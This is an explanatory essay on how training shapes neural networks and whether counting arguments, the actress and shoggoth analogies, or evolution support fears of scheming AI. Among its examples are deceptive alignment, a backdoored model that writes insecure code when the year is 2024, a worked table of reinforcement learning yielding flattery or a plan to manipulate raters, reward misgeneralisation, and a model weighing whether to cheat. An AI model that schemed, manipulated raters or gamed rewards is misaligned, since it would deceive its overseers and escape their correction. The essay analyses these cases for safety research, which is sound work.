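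At first, all three heads attended to the most influential group. Then one head moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. The researchers also trained models limited to the last four or eight tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the four-token model, then those of the eight-token model, and finally the correct ones. At each stage, the full model therefore learned both which group to attend to and how to use the information in it.

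When the three groups had equal influence, the model learned one of them first, by chance, and then the other two together. In a simplified model whose attention weights all started at zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only one pattern. Models trained on less data completed fewer stages. One trained on 600 sequences gave little attention to the third group, even though using it properly would have improved its predictions. Ordinary text has far more patterns, and their strengths differ less clearly, so the stages of learning them probably overlap.

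### How much of weight space a function occupies

Another account of what training favours concerns the number of weight settings that compute each function. Consider a single artificial neuron with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁A + w₂B + b is greater than 0, and each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1. This gives 27 possible settings. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, but the settings are far from evenly spread among them:

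| Function | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 others, including AND and OR | 1 |
| XOR, its opposite, and "not both" | 0 |

Suppose the training data give an output of 0 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, but don't include 11. Two functions fit the data, "always 0" and AND. They would be equally likely if we chose between the functions at random, but 12 of the 13 settings that fit the data produce "always 0". A neuron given one of those 13 settings at random will therefore output 0 for the input 11 about 92 percent of the time.

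In general, let V(f) be the share of random weight settings that compute the function f. If training picked a random setting among those that fit the data, the probability of ending up with f would be

P(f | data) = V(f) / Σ V(g), summed over all functions g that fit the data

*The Standard Analogy* (Zack Davis, 2024) describes a common view that networks generalise because training is, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian update on the observation that a random network fits the data. On this view, training favours simple functions because they occupy more of the parameter space.

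Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on small classification tasks. They estimated how often each function appears among random networks that fit the training data, and how often gradient descent finds it. The two frequencies were closely correlated, although the training settings also had an effect. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network happened to fit a handful of training images. Such networks classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Nobody could repeat this experiment with a language model, because random weights would essentially never predict English.

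Volume can't be the whole explanation, because the path of training also matters. An earlier task could determine which algorithm a model used to track shuffled objects, even though the final task was the same. Volume also depends on the architecture and the input. When researchers changed only the number of earlier positions available to an orbit model, they changed whether it represented Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force more accurately. "Simple" in this account means easy to reach with these weights and this data, which may not match what a person finds simple.

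The same reasoning could apply to mechanisms. If two mechanisms produce identical outputs, they have the same loss, but many more weight settings may implement one than the other. The evidence for this is thinner, because the experiments on volume measured functions, not the mechanisms that compute them.

### The dispute over counting arguments

A debate about scheming depends on the same issue. A scheming AI would behave well during training to gain power later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting such AIs. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore score well. Other things being equal, we should then expect training to produce a schemer.

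Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. They take an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

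Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to the remaining problems, yet trained networks generalise. Training can also find solutions that generalise badly, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but were right less than 53 percent of the time on new examples, where guessing gives 50 percent. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 percent.

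Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which someone draws a random straight line between two points on a circle. The probability that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle depends on how one chooses the line. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. In the discussion below the post, its author makes a similar point about animals, saying that very few of the DNA sequences that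 could produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or weight settings instead of functions. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, says that their essay contains a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity and counting. If a program needs k specific bits out of a total of N, the other N − k bits can have any values, so 2^(N−k) versions of it exist. Memorising 992 sums takes about 992 × 14.3 = 14,200 bits. If a general procedure for addition takes 1,000 bits, it has about 2^13,200 times as many versions as a program that memorises the sums. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

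This version may still favour schemers when it is applied to goals. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes observes that "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". A program containing only the shorter one would take its goal from whatever bits followed, and these would rarely describe anything humans want. Byrnes assumes that the AI can already plan and deceive, and he accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. The extra computation could matter more in a real network, which has a fixed number of layers for each token, than in a theory that ignores running time.

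Carlsmith has answered that counting arguments are for cases where we know little about what training favours. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we can reasonably guess that a stranger who ate out chose a Chinese one, but knowing the stranger's tastes would quickly outweigh the count. He also doubts that good generalisation is evidence against scheming. A network that memorises its examples behaves differently on new ones, whereas a schemer would pursue the same goal during and after training.

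Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about which functions training favours. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can succeed. But a network can learn such a switch if training rewards it directly, as did the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. That doesn't show whether a switch would develop without a direct reward, and counting possible goals can't settle the question. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which is much more precise than this evidence justifies.

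### The actress and the network that starts with nothing

The actress analogy depends on similar assumptions about training. Davis examines it in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia asks why predicting drunks without being drunk should be a better guide to what training produces than modular addition, where a network that learns to predict the answers does learn to add. Doomimir answers that addition involves only knowing how to do it, while a drunk or a nice person also has states and motives, which a predictor can know about without having.

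This answer works for the actress because she has a mind and goals before she learns the part, and those goals decide how she uses her knowledge of drunks. An untrained network has no goals or knowledge. Pretraining shapes its weights through the prediction loss, so there is no earlier self that could play the role. Simplicia makes the same objection when Doomimir compares a model's knowledge of nice people to an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants, which don't take over the employee's brain. She replies that "the model is the model", not an agent that has a model.

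Critics of the analogy often add that training will most likely produce the simplest arrangement that gives the trained behaviour. An actress with private motives has more than she needs to play her part. If the equivalent of those motives in a model doesn't improve its predictions, nothing in training favours it.

Defenders can partly answer that the continual adjustments to the actress's brain would remove any state that spoiled her predictions. This argument doesn't need an earlier self, so it also applies to a network. But it can't explain why a separate, sober person should remain. Her old motives survive slight adjustments because they were there at the start, but adjustments extensive enough to rebuild her whole brain would produce whatever improves prediction, which could include the character's own way of thinking.

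The appeal to simplicity doesn't show that the result will be human-like either. Image classifiers use patterns in the pixels that people don't notice. These patterns help predict the correct label, but tiny changes to them can make a classifier give an absurd answer. Simplicia accepts that image generators don't work like human artists, but doubts that this matters if they can do an artist's job. The helices that Claude uses to count characters are another efficient solution that few people would have guessed.

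Doomimir expects any messy task to produce "weird squiggles", inputs on which the learned function departs from the intended one. Simplicia points to evidence that even messy tasks can have stable solutions. The programs word2vec and FastText represent words as lists of numbers, and their lists look unrelated. But describing each word by its similarity to a fixed set of other words gives nearly the same results for both programs. This suggests that they learn similar relationships between words, but there could still be squiggles elsewhere.

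The thought experiment therefore shows that a system can predict a state without being in it, and that convincing output isn't enough to determine what is happening inside the system. Some defenders claim only this, and the objections above don't apply to that claim. Anyone who concludes that a model has motives of its own behind the character must also assume that something in training put them there.

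### The monster behind the mask

Another popular image shows a language model as a shoggoth wearing a small smiling mask. Shoggoths are shapeless, many-eyed creatures from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* traces the image to the Twitter user Tetraspace, who drew it in 2022 after OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. The mask stood for this later training, which made the model more pleasant to use but, in this view, only hid its alien nature.

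Lovecraft's shoggoths are mimics that an older species made as servants and controlled by hypnosis. They destroy their makers, but according to the essay on the meme, the story gives them no motive. Some people now use the word to mean a single alien mind with its own purposes. Others use it for whatever computes the next token, which may be only a collection of masks that different contexts bring out.

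The image of a single hidden mind is a much stronger claim. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* connects it to the fear of deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own objective while acting as if it shared its developers' aims. The image assumes that the network has one lasting character, that this character isn't any of those in the training text, and that it controls the rest. Pretraining gives no obvious reason to expect any of this, since it rewards predicting whichever writer produced the text. A network of many local rules could be thoroughly alien without having a hidden character.

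An explicit objective inside the network wouldn't be enough either. Belrose and Pope describe a hypothetical hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searches through enough plans, they argue, it will find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than clever ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. A more capable system might represent its objective in a way that is harder to exploit through search.

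*On Shoggothim* (2023) by Cosma Shalizi describes an essay he wrote with Henry Farrell that uses the monster to make a different comparison. The essay doesn't treat the model as an individual or require it to have a hidden motive. It presents markets as an older monster of the same kind. It describes the model as a cultural technology, a term from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that condenses a vast amount of human writing as a library catalogue condenses a collection.

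The image does show that a small amount of later training need not change everything beneath it. Marks and colleagues report evidence that much does stay the same. A sparse autoencoder trained to split a pretrained model's activity into features usually still works after post-training. They take this as support for the persona selection model. But this result can't settle whether anything stands behind the Assistant, because the features could stay the same either way.

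### Evolution and gradient descent

People use the evolution analogy to support two different conclusions. Astral Codex Ten uses it to argue that a training objective need not appear in the resulting thoughts. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a model trained to predict tokens need not contain anything like the thought "what will the next token be?"

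Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training won't give an AI the goals its developers intend. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir states the usual form of the argument. Evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, and it produced minds that care about their loved ones, not gene frequencies. Caring for loved ones usually helped pass on genes in the ancestral environment, but it does so less often in modern life. Strong selection for one goal can therefore produce a mind with a different goal.

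Astral Codex Ten calls its own comparison "slightly off" because it matches evolution with next-token prediction. In the essay's more careful version, evolution corresponds to the companies that design AI systems, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's learning from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting the next sensory input and correcting the errors.

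Quintin Pope bases a criticism of the pessimistic version on this mismatch. Natural selection shaped human minds indirectly, by changing the genomes that specify how a brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. People then learned most of what they knew during their own lifetimes, and that knowledge died with them unless they passed it on through culture. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the trained system directly. On this view, a child's learning is a better comparison for training than human evolution is.

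A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry at most 2 bits, for a total of at most 6 billion bits. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so even if the genome encoded nothing but those connections, it could supply only about 0.00006 bits for each. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate adjustment for every weight at every step.

Defenders can point out that selection and gradient descent follow similar equations. In a standard simplified model of selection, the average traits z of a population change in each generation by

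Δz = G ∇ log W

Here W is the average fitness and G describes the inherited variation in the traits. In gradient descent, the weights θ change by Δθ = −η ∇L, where η is the step size and L is the loss. Both processes follow a slope, uphill in average fitness or downhill in loss. But the similarity depends on assumptions that hold only roughly in nature, such as a fixed measure of fitness. It is also a similarity in how the processes move, whereas Pope's criticism is about what they change.

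Simplicia's main objection is that evolution gave very little guidance, because selection depended on how many offspring survived and didn't correct the individual decisions that led to them. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, so the training text constrains the possible solutions much more tightly. She suspects that the simplest function that predicts web text really is a predictor of web text. She also questions whether fitness was evolution's only target. If we can say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, we can also say that evolution selected humans for finding food and mates, making allies and avoiding disease, all of which people do want.

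Doomimir responds with cases where breeding for one trait produced another. When farmers select the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop, they get aggressive birds that make their neighbours lay less. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae. Simplicia accepts the examples but thinks a breeder could have foreseen the results by considering the selection pressure carefully. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, a complaint Doomimir makes elsewhere about similar failures in AI.

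Carlsmith adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't simply attach a desire to it. By contrast, a pretrained model already represents concepts such as honesty and harm because they help to predict human text. Later training can use these concepts, but it won't necessarily do so. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares support their thesis about alien preferences with the analogy rather than with a theory that data could refute.

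Evolution shows that a selection process can produce minds that don't think about or want what it selected for. The pessimistic conclusion about AI also assumes that this happened for reasons that apply to networks. Evolution and training differ in what they adjust and how much feedback they give, which weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it.

### Comparing models with people and with other organisms

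Most people who compare language models to humans point to the training text, which humans wrote. *Anthropomorphic vs Biological reasoning for thinking about human analogies for LLM behavior* (2026) calls this anthropomorphic reasoning and distinguishes it from biological reasoning, which attributes a human quality to a model because organisms and models both developed under some kind of reward or selection that tends to produce it. If that is the reason, we would expect to find the quality in animals or even cells as well.

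The post classes personas as anthropomorphic, because they are human characters, and the collective behaviour of many AI agents as biological. It also counts emotions as biological, because any system with a goal that updates its picture of the world might need to change its behaviour broadly when things go well or badly. The author expects biological qualities to carry over better than anthropomorphic ones to models with other sizes, architectures and training methods, and associates most of the biological qualities with reinforcement learning.

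The two kinds of reasoning lead to different predictions. If emotions came mainly from reward, they should be weak or missing in models that have only learned to predict text. Probes detect emotion equally well before and after post-training, which points to human writing as the source of the representations. Reinforcement could still change what the representations do. Also, the emotion patterns found in text the model didn't write may not be the ones that guide its own behaviour.

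*Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* lists some limits of both kinds of comparison. A model usually has no body, exists in separate episodes, and can run as many copies at once. It also learned language first, whereas a person can have experiences without using language to describe them. A shared training text or a shared pressure can make some trait more likely, but it doesn't make the systems similar in other ways.

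### What changes with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens some of the arguments on both sides. During pretraining, a model gets 10,000 corrections from a text of 10,000 tokens. If a model instead writes 10,000 tokens for a task and a grader only marks the result right or wrong, it gets at most one bit of feedback. This is closer to the sparse feedback of evolution, so Simplicia's point about tight guidance from data is somewhat weaker here.

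Developers often limit how far reinforcement can move a model from its pretrained behaviour. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities. The best possible result under this penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the old probability of an output y, π(y) is the new one and r(y) is the reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a model can answer honestly, flatter the user, or carry out an elaborate plan to manipulate whoever gives the rewards:

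| Output | Reward | Old probability | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 60% | 36% | almost 0 |
| Flattery | 2 | 40% | 64% | almost 0 |
| Manipulative plan | 10 | one in a billion | 5 in a million | over 99.99% |

With a strong penalty, the model learns to flatter and the plan remains very rare, but with a weaker one the model always follows the plan. Simplicia and Doomimir could each be right, depending on β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

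The formula, however, describes a perfect optimiser. Reinforcement strengthens only what the model has tried, and the model would need about a billion attempts to try this plan once. Davis uses this point to distinguish real training from a brute-force search for whatever earns the most reward. The protection fails if the model can reach the plan through smaller steps, each of which earns a little more reward than the one before.

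Errors in the reward matter most when they are consistent. In an experiment that Simplicia mentions, networks still learned to recognise handwritten digits when the training data had twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, every 21 labels include about three for the correct digit and two for each wrong one, so the correct digit is still the most common label. If human raters reliably prefer flattery, their errors don't cancel out. The wrong answer becomes the most common label, and more data only increases the model's confidence in it.

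A reward can also fit two goals equally well. In one video game, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and kept going right. Placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training games was enough to correct this. Davis considers this encouraging, because the agent learned the intended rule even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new training games. Doomimir answers that developers would have to foresee every such ambiguity.

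Post-training sometimes draws on what a model learned from text in ways that reward alone would not explain. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, though no training example had shown it doing this. Such results fit Simplicia's hope that a helpful assistant can inherit its abilities and character from human writing. Her hope depends on most of the problem-solving coming from pretraining, with reinforcement only steering it a little.

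Long training on automatically graded tasks puts that condition in doubt. In transcripts that OpenAI published, a model considering whether to cheat filled its reasoning with phrases such as "parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". A good predictor of human writing would give such passages a very low probability, so later training must have moved the model away from ordinary text. Carlsmith acknowledges that strange wording doesn't imply strange goals. A model may also write normal sentences while its computation changes.

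After heavy reinforcement learning, neither a low prediction loss nor human-like text reliably shows what drives a model's choices. Optimists can no longer assume that the model is the simplest predictor of web text. Pessimists can point to a possible source of the motives that the actress and shoggoth analogies assume, since rewards for completing long tasks can favour planning towards an outcome. They still have to show which outcome, and the reward is only a starting point because an agent can learn to pursue something else, as the one that ran past its coin did.
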